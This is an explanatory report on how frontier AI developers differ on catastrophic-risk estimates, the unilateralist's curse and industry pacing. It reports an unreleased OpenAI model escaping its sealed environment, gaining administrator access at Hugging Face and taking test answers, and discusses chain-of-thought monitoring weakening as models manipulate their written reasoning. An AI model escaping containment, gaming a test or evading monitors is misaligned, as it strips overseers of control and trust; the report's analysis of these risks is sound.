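# How far frontier AI developers disagree about catastrophic risk, and whose view sets the pace

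## The estimates, the developers and what the unilateralist's curse predicts

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their leaders and staff disagree widely about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. The companies also compete, and each decides largely on its own what to train and when to release it, so it matters whose estimate of the danger the industry ends up acting on.

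The disagreement reached a wide audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The post passed 150 million views (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

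In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". He also said he did not understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. The essay does list keeping control of superintelligence (AI beyond human ability) among the problems to solve. *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Will Not Kill Us* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that he attached a condition to that assurance, "if we do a good job and act responsibly". But when rival companies called for a coordinated slowdown that September, Zuckerberg kept Meta out of it and argued that individual laboratories can and should make their own technology safe, as Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (2026).

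One company's head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction above 10%, while another company's chief executive thinks such talk is misplaced. The two companies are competing for the same customers, and neither can stop the other.

### What p(doom) means

People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, but many others have no end date. Some statements are conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and adds that most people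 could then die. Because that forecast is about control and depends on how superintelligence is built, it does not convert into a ten-year chance of extinction. Even a plain "10%" is ambiguous. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a laboratory can use it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people outside hear a safety warning.

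### The developers

As of December 2026 the main frontier developers are these:

- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Its chief executive is Sam Altman.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, makes the Muse models and an agent of the same name.
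- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, makes the Grok models.
- The leading Chinese laboratories include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team. They are best known abroad for models with open weights, meaning that they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them.

None of these companies has a single p(doom). In November 2026, after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obtained with Claude, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, also quotes Wang rejecting any "handover" of society to AI. That sounds closer to Hubinger's view than to the August essay. Predicting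 what a company will do requires knowing the estimate held by whoever can order a training run or a release, and Zuckerberg describes Meta as founder-controlled.

### Pace and industry practice

Pace is how fast the most capable models improve and come into use. Industry practice is what developers do about training, release, openness and safeguards. The two affect each other, but one company can set the pace while another changes industry practice.

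In his August essay, Zuckerberg takes a position on both pace and practice. He argues that any policy slowing American releases, even by a month, could endanger American leadership. He proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that officials can secure critical systems without delaying the public release. On practice, he promises that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, and that Meta will go back to publishing some models openly. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was releasing the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer, with a version of its foundational model Muse Spark 1.2 to follow within weeks. Safety practices can also slow releases; Zuckerberg has linked a delay in shipping Muse to work on security.

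A developer behind the frontier can still change practice for everybody by publishing its model's weights. Once other people hold copies, the developer cannot recall them or enforce any safeguard on them, even though the release does not advance the frontier. A company with strict safeguards, meanwhile, may set the pace by releasing the strongest model each time. "The least worried developer decides" therefore combines two claims, one about safeguards and one about the pace of capabilities, and the evidence may support one without the other.

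### How the curse works

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed situations in which any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects all of them. They argued that such steps happen too often, because the actor who most underestimates the harm decides. Their paper does not discuss AI. In one of its examples, twenty countries are each able to cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that the benefits exceed the costs and cools the climate for everyone. In a real case, a grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, believing that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

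The reasoning behind the unilateralist's curse comes from auctions. Bidders' guesses about what an item is worth scatter around its true value, and the highest guess wins, so the winner tends to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. In the unilateralist's curse, the bidder is an actor who wants to do good, and the bid is an estimate of how much good an action would do.

In the model, V is the unknown true value of the step to the world. Each of N actors sees V plus an independent random error and acts if the sum is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, nobody should act, but each actor does so by mistake with probability p = 1 − F(−V). All N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

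Now take a step with a true value of −1 and developers whose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer acts only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or 42%, so at least one acts with probability 58%. With ten developers it is 82%. Each individual developer is exactly as careful as before. The same calculation for milder and graver harms gives:

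| True value of the step | One developer acts | At least one of five acts | At least one of ten acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% |

The curse is strongest for steps that are somewhat harmful and much weaker for those that are plainly disastrous, but its strength depends on the harm relative to the spread of developers' errors. If a step is twice as harmful and the developers' errors are also twice as large, the figure is again 58%. Published p(doom) figures range from far below 1% to above 99%, so if they reflect honest judgement, the errors in this field are very large.

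The actors in the model are unselfish, and their estimates are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic. If they pooled their estimates, the errors would mostly cancel, and the average would move closer to the truth as the group grew. In these situations, however, the actor with the highest estimate is the one who acts, and the highest estimate rises further above the truth as more actors join. Real companies also want revenue, which can push them to act too, so a test of the curse has to distinguish it from ordinary commercial racing.

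Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position make themselves less ready to act alone. One way is for each to reason that its own decision only matters if everybody else has judged the step to be worse, and to demand a better estimate before going ahead. In their illustration, where the true values of possible steps are themselves spread around zero, the right bar for acting is an estimate of 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. Other ways are to hold a majority vote or to defer to the law, though they point out that national laws can simply move the problem up a level, since the country keenest on the step is the likeliest to permit it. (Not everyone wants a cure. An essay called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes that acting alone does more harm than good, and Bostrom and colleagues themselves grant that mavericks started much of what people now recognize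 as progress.)

The News International's *Why Mark Zuckerberg isn’t backing calls to slow down AI development* (2026) quotes a post in which Zuckerberg wrote that every laboratory has both a duty and good reason of its own "to move at the pace required to train its models safely". Each laboratory would then follow its own estimate of the risk, which is the rule that produces the unilateralist's curse. Anthropic and OpenAI follow the same rule whenever they release a model on their own judgement, whatever they say about the danger. Zuckerberg argues that liability and the loss of users' trust punish careless laboratories, and they probably do for ordinary harms. But nobody could collect damages after an extinction, and a developer weighs any possible penalty by its own estimate of how likely the harm is, so liability deters the least worried developer least.

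The same arithmetic applies to agreements. When a plan needs everyone to take part, any single actor can spoil it, and Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development, is such a plan if it works only when every developer joins. In that case, the developer that sees the least value in it can end it by staying out.

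### The curse in terms of p(doom)

Developers do not publish estimates of V, but some of their leaders and staff do publish probabilities. To translate, suppose a step either goes well, for a gain of 1, or ends in catastrophe, for a loss of 9. A developer that puts the probability of catastrophe at p expects (1 − p) × 1 − p × 9, which is 1 − 10p. Going ahead looks worthwhile to it whenever p is below 10%. Here are five developers with invented estimates:

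| Developer | Estimate of catastrophe | Expected value of the step | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25% | −1.5 | holds back |
| B | 20% | −1.0 | holds back |
| C | 12% | −0.2 | holds back |
| D | 8% | +0.2 | acts |
| E | 2% | +0.8 | acts |

The average estimate is 13.4%, which gives the step an expected value of −0.34. The developers would reject the step if they decided by the average, and they would also reject it, three to two, if they voted. It happens anyway, because D and E can each take it without anyone else's consent. Persuading E alone would not prevent it, since D's estimate is also low enough for D to go ahead.

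The 10% line depends on the stakes. If the loss is k times the gain, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + k), and developers may disagree about k as much as about p. If B, at 20%, thinks the loss is only three times the gain, its break-even point is 25% and it goes ahead. E, at 2%, would stop if it thought the loss was a hundred times the gain. So a developer with a high p(doom) may still build, even without assuming that a rival will do so anyway. The public figures also don't match the probabilities in this example, because a stated p(doom) usually covers AI as a whole over many years, whereas a decision about one model depends on how much risk that model adds.

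### What should be observable

If the unilateralist's curse applies to the industry, the developers least worried about catastrophic risk will set the pace by training and releasing the most capable models of the day. They will also be the first to relax safety practices, for example by dropping a safeguard or publishing the weights of a dangerous model. If the most worried companies kept reaching the frontier first, that would be strong evidence against the curse as an explanation of pace, but it could still explain practice.

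The other developers should then follow. This prediction adds to the theory, because in the cases that Bostrom and colleagues describe, one act is enough. The rabbits, for example, spread by themselves. Published weights work in much the same way, but when a stronger model runs only on its maker's own servers, its release decides matters for everyone only if rivals respond. Zuckerberg's essay describes why they might: competitors copy innovations within months, even a two-month lead is extremely valuable, and a laboratory that keeps its AI from working on its own improvement will fall behind. If that is right, developers that had held back, as opposed to those that had planned the same release all along, should take the same step soon after the first mover and cite the first mover when they explain why.

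More developers should also lead to earlier steps. The model leaves out time, but it can be added by assuming that a step starts out harmful and its true value rises by 0.5 a year as safeguards improve, with the same errors as before. A lone developer would, on average, act just as the step became worth taking. The most optimistic of five errors averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero, so with five developers the first to act does so about 2.3 years too soon on average. With ten, the figure is 1.54, and the first acts about 3.1 years too soon, nine months earlier than with five. The real effect is probably smaller, since developers read the same research and hire from one another, and so share many of their errors. It will also be hard to isolate, because money and computing power have grown along with the number of developers, and they bring steps forward too.

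## Leaders who call the risk serious and build anyway

In 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also included Lila Ibrahim, then Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI. The statement contains no probability or date, so people who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in four could both sign it. It includes no call to stop building AI, and all of these companies continued to do so.

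Some of the leaders have since been more specific. *Behind the Curtain*, a June 2025 Axios column, collected several of the figures below, and Royle (2026) put the question to Ibrahim for Fortune in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*.

| Leader | Date | Estimate | Outcome | By when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | catastrophe on the scale of civilization | no date |
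| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date |
| Amodei | September 2026 | a "worry", without odds | AI agents take over the internet | 6–12 months |
| Musk | reported 2025 | up to 20% | AI destroys the world | no date |
| Altman | to December 2026 | no firm figure found | – | – |
| Hassabis | 2025 | "non-zero" | existential catastrophe | no date |
| Ibrahim | August 2026 | "not zero" | human extinction | no date |
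| Pachocki | September 2026 | an expectation, without odds | AI that improves itself | a few years |

Only two of these statements come with a date, and neither of those two is a forecast of extinction.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei gave his first range on a podcast, and it covered misuse of AI by people and governments as well as loss of control over AI. By June 2025 Axios was quoting the range as his p(doom), defined as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. He told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Royle, repeating this later figure, similarly explained that what might go badly was "our existence". But things could go that badly with nearly everyone still alive. For example, Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI could make autocratic repression permanent. The 25% is therefore best read as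 an upper limit on his estimate of the chance of extinction, which may be much lower.

His requests to governments grew quickly during 2026. In January he published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He still thought then that transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety practices, were "the right place to start" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June he was comparing frontier models to aircraft and proposing that the US government be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He added that AI might come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, "perhaps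 relatively soon", and that this could call for harsher rules, but he advised against going further than the dangers already in view required.

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, and he thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

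His other reason was an incident at OpenAI. According to *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, a Chinese account from Wallstreetcn, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its sealed environment while working on a test problem. Over the next few dozen hours, it gained administrator rights at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers from a database there. Amodei described the agents involved as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed individual members for the group. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That harm would fall far short of human extinction. His statement is the easiest in the table to check because its window runs from March to September 2027.

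Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days before this essay appeared. On September 13, the day after the essay's publication, Amodei replied on CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes this reply, compares the two men's texts and finds that they agree on the danger and disagree on the remedy. Coxon thought a solution might need a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also objected to a private company launching something this consequential on its own, and paddo complains that Amodei's answer was for Anthropic to choose its own pace while outside evaluators watch. That describes only the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan. The second is common limits for companies in democratic countries, with government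 support, and the third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

Amodei was blunter about the industry than about his own company. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI.

In his most recent long statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 30, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risks depend on what developers and governments do, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". If so, his 25% was partly a forecast of how well people would behave, and he can hold it while believing that his own company reduces the risk. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and "has to take this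 position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The objection has some force, because Amodei names things that affect the risk, such as careful training, inspection of a model's inner workings and willingness to hold a model back, but doesn't establish how far they would reduce it.

### Elon Musk and Sam Altman

Musk's estimates of the risk have ranged from 10 to 30%, and he has given 20% most often. His position on slowing down has been less steady. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and that July he announced xAI. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writes that Musk had since "pointedly not joined" the industry's calls for a slowdown. Then, on September 12, 2026, an hour after Amodei published his pacing essay, Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario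 is right". Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted him among three chief executives calling for a global slowdown, though his three-word comment is thin evidence for that.

Musk also expects enormous benefits from AI if it goes well. Royle reports that Musk told The Economist "money won't matter in 2036", because AI and robots will make goods so cheap that governments can pay everyone a high income. This is compatible with a 20% chance of ruin, since it describes what he expects from the other 80%, and it may explain why he builds AI despite the risk.

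Altman is harder to place. He signed the extinction statement, and in June 2025 he wrote that the industry was "building a brain for the world". Axios quoted that line beside other people's estimates, but he has not attached a firm probability to such remarks. On the day of the pacing essay he posted "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Berkowitz treats both statements as part of the industry's turn toward caution. Postponing a share sale costs the company something, but it doesn't by itself slow a training run.

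### Google DeepMind

Hassabis has declined to put a number on the risk. On a podcast in July 2025 he called it "non-zero" and probably non-negligible, and said that a figure would suggest more precision than anybody has. He responded warmly to the pacing essay, writing that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through". He was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he signed the 2023 statement. According to Berkowitz, he now chairs the laboratory and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so he may no longer be the one who decides on releases.

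Ibrahim, now the laboratory's chief AI readiness officer, has a similar view. She told Royle that the risk is "not zero" and that saying more would be guessing. She still thinks it would be irresponsible not to discuss existential risk, because the pandemic reminded her that the catastrophes people expect are not always the ones that happen. She also recalled that investors in the internet and social media never sat down to discuss what could go wrong. She is just as sceptical of confident optimism, including Musk's, because she thinks the technology is moving too fast for anyone to predict where it leads.

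Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 40% could both call it "not zero." The phrase may well be a more honest statement of what she knows than a percentage, but neither it nor Hassabis's version shows how worried Google DeepMind is.

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, went slightly further in 2025. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was optimistic even though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". According to Axios, he reasoned that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent catastrophe. That would make the final probability of catastrophe lower than the underlying risk. But his reasoning relies on people noticing the danger in time, which a sudden loss of control would prevent.

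### Jakub Pachocki

The most detailed warning from OpenAI came from its chief scientist, Pachocki, six days before Amodei's essay. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) begins with a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague stayed at the office after early results on models that reason step by step, trying to absorb that they would "see machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". Three years on, he strongly expects progress to continue at its current rate until AI improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, summarizes Pachocki's timing as "a few years" and adds that Pachocki thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences.

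The central claim of OpenAI's chief scientist is that no laboratory, including OpenAI, has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in The AI Downside, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'*, 2026). Scaling means using more computing power to train stronger models.

Developers have two main ways to give a model good values, and Pachocki thinks both have weaknesses. They can reward good behaviour during training, which works in situations like the ones they trained on but can fail elsewhere. The agents in the Hugging Face incident kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking into a company's systems. Developers can also rely on the sense of decency that a model picks up from human writing. According to Wallstreetcn, Pachocki thinks this gives way under heavy training pressure, when a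 model that seems broadly kind learns to reason its way to whatever gets the task done.

OpenAI's main safeguard against a model with bad aims has been to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki concedes that this method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with conversation and software tool use, and they are getting better at manipulating what they write. Stronger models can also think well without writing anything down, a point that Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) includes in its account of the essay.

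He still did not propose that OpenAI stop. He reported only one act of restraint. OpenAI believed that a little more computing power would give its models another jump in mathematics, but used that power to automate alignment research instead. That shifts effort between projects without reducing the total. The AI Downside notes that on the day the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Two days later, when Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that the moment "calls for extreme caution".

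### Why they build

Under the break-even formula in the previous section, 1/(1 + k), a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% should go ahead only if a catastrophe would be less than three times as bad as success would be good. At 20%, the limit is four times. Hardly anyone would defend building AI on those terms. These leaders instead dispute that the choice is between AI and no AI.

Amodei still starts with the benefits, and thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. To him, then, delay means more people die. But the same essay asks for a delay, so he evidently thinks some lives are worth risking to make the technology safer. He differs from those who want a full stop partly in how long a delay he would accept.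 He wrote that even an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

He also thinks that if Anthropic didn't build AI, others would, and he most often names authoritarian states. He therefore argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because beyond that point Chinese projects working at full speed would overtake them. Coxon described Anthropic's version of this belief less kindly, saying its people think that "no one else will act responsibly", and so they must build AI themselves despite the risk.

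Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top" and denies that the company is trying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Under this strategy, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, the practice helps it recruit and sell, and competitors copy it. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei tells them to let the companies they turned down know. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest. The strategy works best for whoever is in the lead, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz bases his objection on this admission. He argues that a leading company draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence as well as one toward better practice, and that if the best practice on offer is still inadequate, the improvement in practice isn't worth the faster race to superintelligence.

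Whether this strategy makes sense depends on how the risk with the company in the field compares with the risk without it, and a p(doom) doesn't include that comparison. Suppose a founder thought the chance of catastrophe was 25% with the company and 27% without it. Building would then be the safer choice. But if the company's presence sped up other developers and the chance without it was really 23%, the founder ought to close the company, even though their p(doom) would still be 25%. Amodei believes that Anthropic lowers the overall risk. In his account of the strategy, I can find no estimate of how much, and outsiders have no good way to measure it.

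Their last reason is that safety research needs frontier models. Amodei recalls that in 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any real extent. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. For years this was an argument for building stronger models. By September 2026 he was using it to argue for slowing down, because the models were finally worth studying and there was too little time to study them.

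Pachocki argues that the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others, though he adds that this must not excuse recklessness. He also wants an automated researcher to work on alignment. Huxiu attacks both points in a commentary hostile to any slowdown. It argues that a developer that can't understand its models is proposing to solve the problem with another model it can't understand. It adds that when someone says his own company must be fastest and everyone should go slower, only the first part is likely to happen. The first criticism is weaker than it sounds, because people can often check work they couldn't have produced. The second is harder to answer without an agreement that also binds competitors.

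Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic itself would judge whether that condition had been met.

### Where they part

The six leaders in the table agree that the danger is real, and all but Ibrahim endorsed a slower pace within a single week. They agree much less on who should have the power to stop a release. Amodei has wanted the government to have it since June 2026. When a senator asked Altman in May 2025 about a European-style system of prior government approval, he said it would be "disastrous". In his September 2026 post, he endorsed pacing but did not mention approval. Pachocki is closer to Amodei because he wants formal safety bars, with international coordination to enforce them. Musk's three words and Hassabis's two sentences do not settle who should have the power.

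They also differ on what a company should do before any law exists. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki says OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself as needed, but cannot solve the problem alone. "As needed" lets OpenAI decide how much to hold back. Amodei has given figures for Anthropic's restraint, and they are small. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revises his earlier comparison of Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour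 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the 14-day promise, he changed the lower speed to 85.

In late November the argument turned to what people should want from superintelligence once it exists. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to it. Altman said humans should stay in charge. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning.

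## Leaders who play the risk down or do not discuss it

Mark Zuckerberg has given no probability that AI causes a catastrophe. His place at the low end of the ranking is an inference from how he talks about people who are worried, which has been consistent for years. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’* (Lui, 2017) describes him attacking Musk's views on AI in a live broadcast. In 2024 he counted deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks" and said he lay awake worrying more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI". Both quotations appear in a company-by-company record compiled in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

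He does treat loss of control as a real possibility, though. In *The Future is for Everyone*, which Meta published on August 10, 2026, he says "the ultimate question" is how humanity keeps power over AI, and he accepts that the worst outcome puts humanity in peril. He told Sources, a technology newsletter, that he published the essay then because Meta believed it was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and he wanted people to know his values before those models arrived.

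### Concentrated power as the danger

Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others'. It could not be good to everyone, however carefully its makers trained it. Knapp (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, quotes him calling a single superintelligence that is good to everyone "literally impossible". He concludes that whoever held the only superintelligence, including AI itself, would use it at everyone else's expense.

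His remedy is to give everyone a superintelligent agent that pursues its user's goals. These agents would compete and check one another, as people and firms do in an economy. Several frontier laboratories whose models had different values would add a further check. Zuckerberg therefore thinks the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself, even in the name of safety. He repeated this in a September podcast, calling the practice "quite dangerous" and saying he was "much more worried" about a few laboratories or people controlling something so capable, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

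This complicates the simple story of the unilateralist's curse, in which the optimist thinks a step does little harm. Zuckerberg thinks wide release makes the world safer and restraint makes it more dangerous. He could hold that view with a fairly high p(doom). Someone might put the risk at 20% if one laboratory pulls ahead and at 2% if everyone has the technology, and would then want to release quickly because of the risk. (Those figures are invented; he has offered none.)

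### The lawyer and the hacker

Zuckerberg relies heavily on two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford better counsel. Similarly, one person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses, making every system more secure.

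The first example works because a court already provides most of the safety. A judge whom neither side controls decides the case, both sides follow the same procedure, and the loser can usually appeal. Two equally good lawyers balance each other within those rules. Agents acting on the open internet are also subject to law, but nobody has to approve their actions before they take effect.

Cybersecurity has no judge, so the balance depends on whether defence keeps up with attack. Zuckerberg has real evidence on his side. Widely used open-source software has often proved more secure because more people look for its flaws. He also notes that Hugging Face used openly available models to patch its systems after an unreleased OpenAI model broke in, which fits his worry about models that laboratories keep to themselves. But the open models helped with repairs after the break-in. An attacker needs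 only one weakness, while a defender has to find them all and then persuade thousands of organisations to install the fixes. If attackers can exploit a flaw within a day and a hospital takes a month to update its computers, giving both the same AI leaves the hospital exposed for most of that month. Zuckerberg expects the problem to end once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure, and he may be right, but the dangerous period comes before then.

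He wants an uneven balance, in which police and armies always have more resources than criminals, including more computing power to run the same models. To that end, he proposes giving the government early access to new models. This is a better answer to hacking than to disease. More computing power may help to design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test, manufacture and inject it. On biological weapons, he recommends tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of treatments, and says that if harmful cases begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy".

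Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would deal with a harm that nobody gets to learn from, such as an engineered pandemic. The column is hostile, and its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but I think this is the most damaging criticism of Zuckerberg's essay. Waiting for examples of harm is reasonable when the first example is small. His evidence that it will be small is that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, but that record predates expert help from AI.

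### When the agents share a flaw

Even a perfect balance among users would leave another worry, which is that their agents might all go wrong in the same way. Imagine a thousand agents, each with a 1% chance of turning against the people it serves. On average ten of them will do so. What happens next depends on whether they fail separately or together:

| How the agents are built | Average number that fail | Chance that all fail at once |
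| --- | --- | --- |
| Every agent fails independently | 10 | effectively zero |
| Five models, 200 agents on each, with independent flaws | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| One model behind all the agents | 10 | 1 in 100 |

In the first case, 990 sound agents are left to deal with ten bad ones, which is the world Zuckerberg describes. In the last case, there may be no sound agents left to check the bad ones. The middle row shows that his call for several laboratories with different values is a serious answer, since even five independent models make a total failure very unlikely. But this depends on the models being independent, and the laboratories use similar training methods on similar data. Zuckerberg also wants the law to protect distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which could pass a flaw from one company's model to the next.

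Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralised AI, raised a related objection on the day the essay appeared. According to Shimabukuro (2026), he agreed with the goal but pointed out that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. If every personal superintelligence runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licence, Meta can change all of them. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, adds that Meta is one of five companies that own about two-thirds of the world's computing power. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this objection. He promises a private mode that even Meta could not see into, and he has given Meta's independent directors a role in approving releases. Publishing a model's weights reduces Meta's control further, because users can then run the model without Meta, although every copy starts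 with the same flaws.

He is even more optimistic about alignment. He argues that people will not trust an agent with their money or messages if it works against them, so by the time billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, the companies must have solved alignment. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, quotes the commercial version of this argument: "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them".

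This argument is persuasive for everyday faults, since users do abandon products that ignore their instructions. But wide use shows only that a product satisfies people most of the time, and is weak evidence about rare failures or harms that users can't see. Meta's social networks, for example, have billions of users, yet in August 2026 the company agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about harm to children and teenagers (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

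### If one system improves itself

Zuckerberg himself describes how the balance could fail. A system working on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He calls such a system "the singular superintelligence we fear". He also thinks a laboratory that does not pursue self-improvement will fall behind, so he wants Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting "the significant majority" of that capacity to goals that people set.

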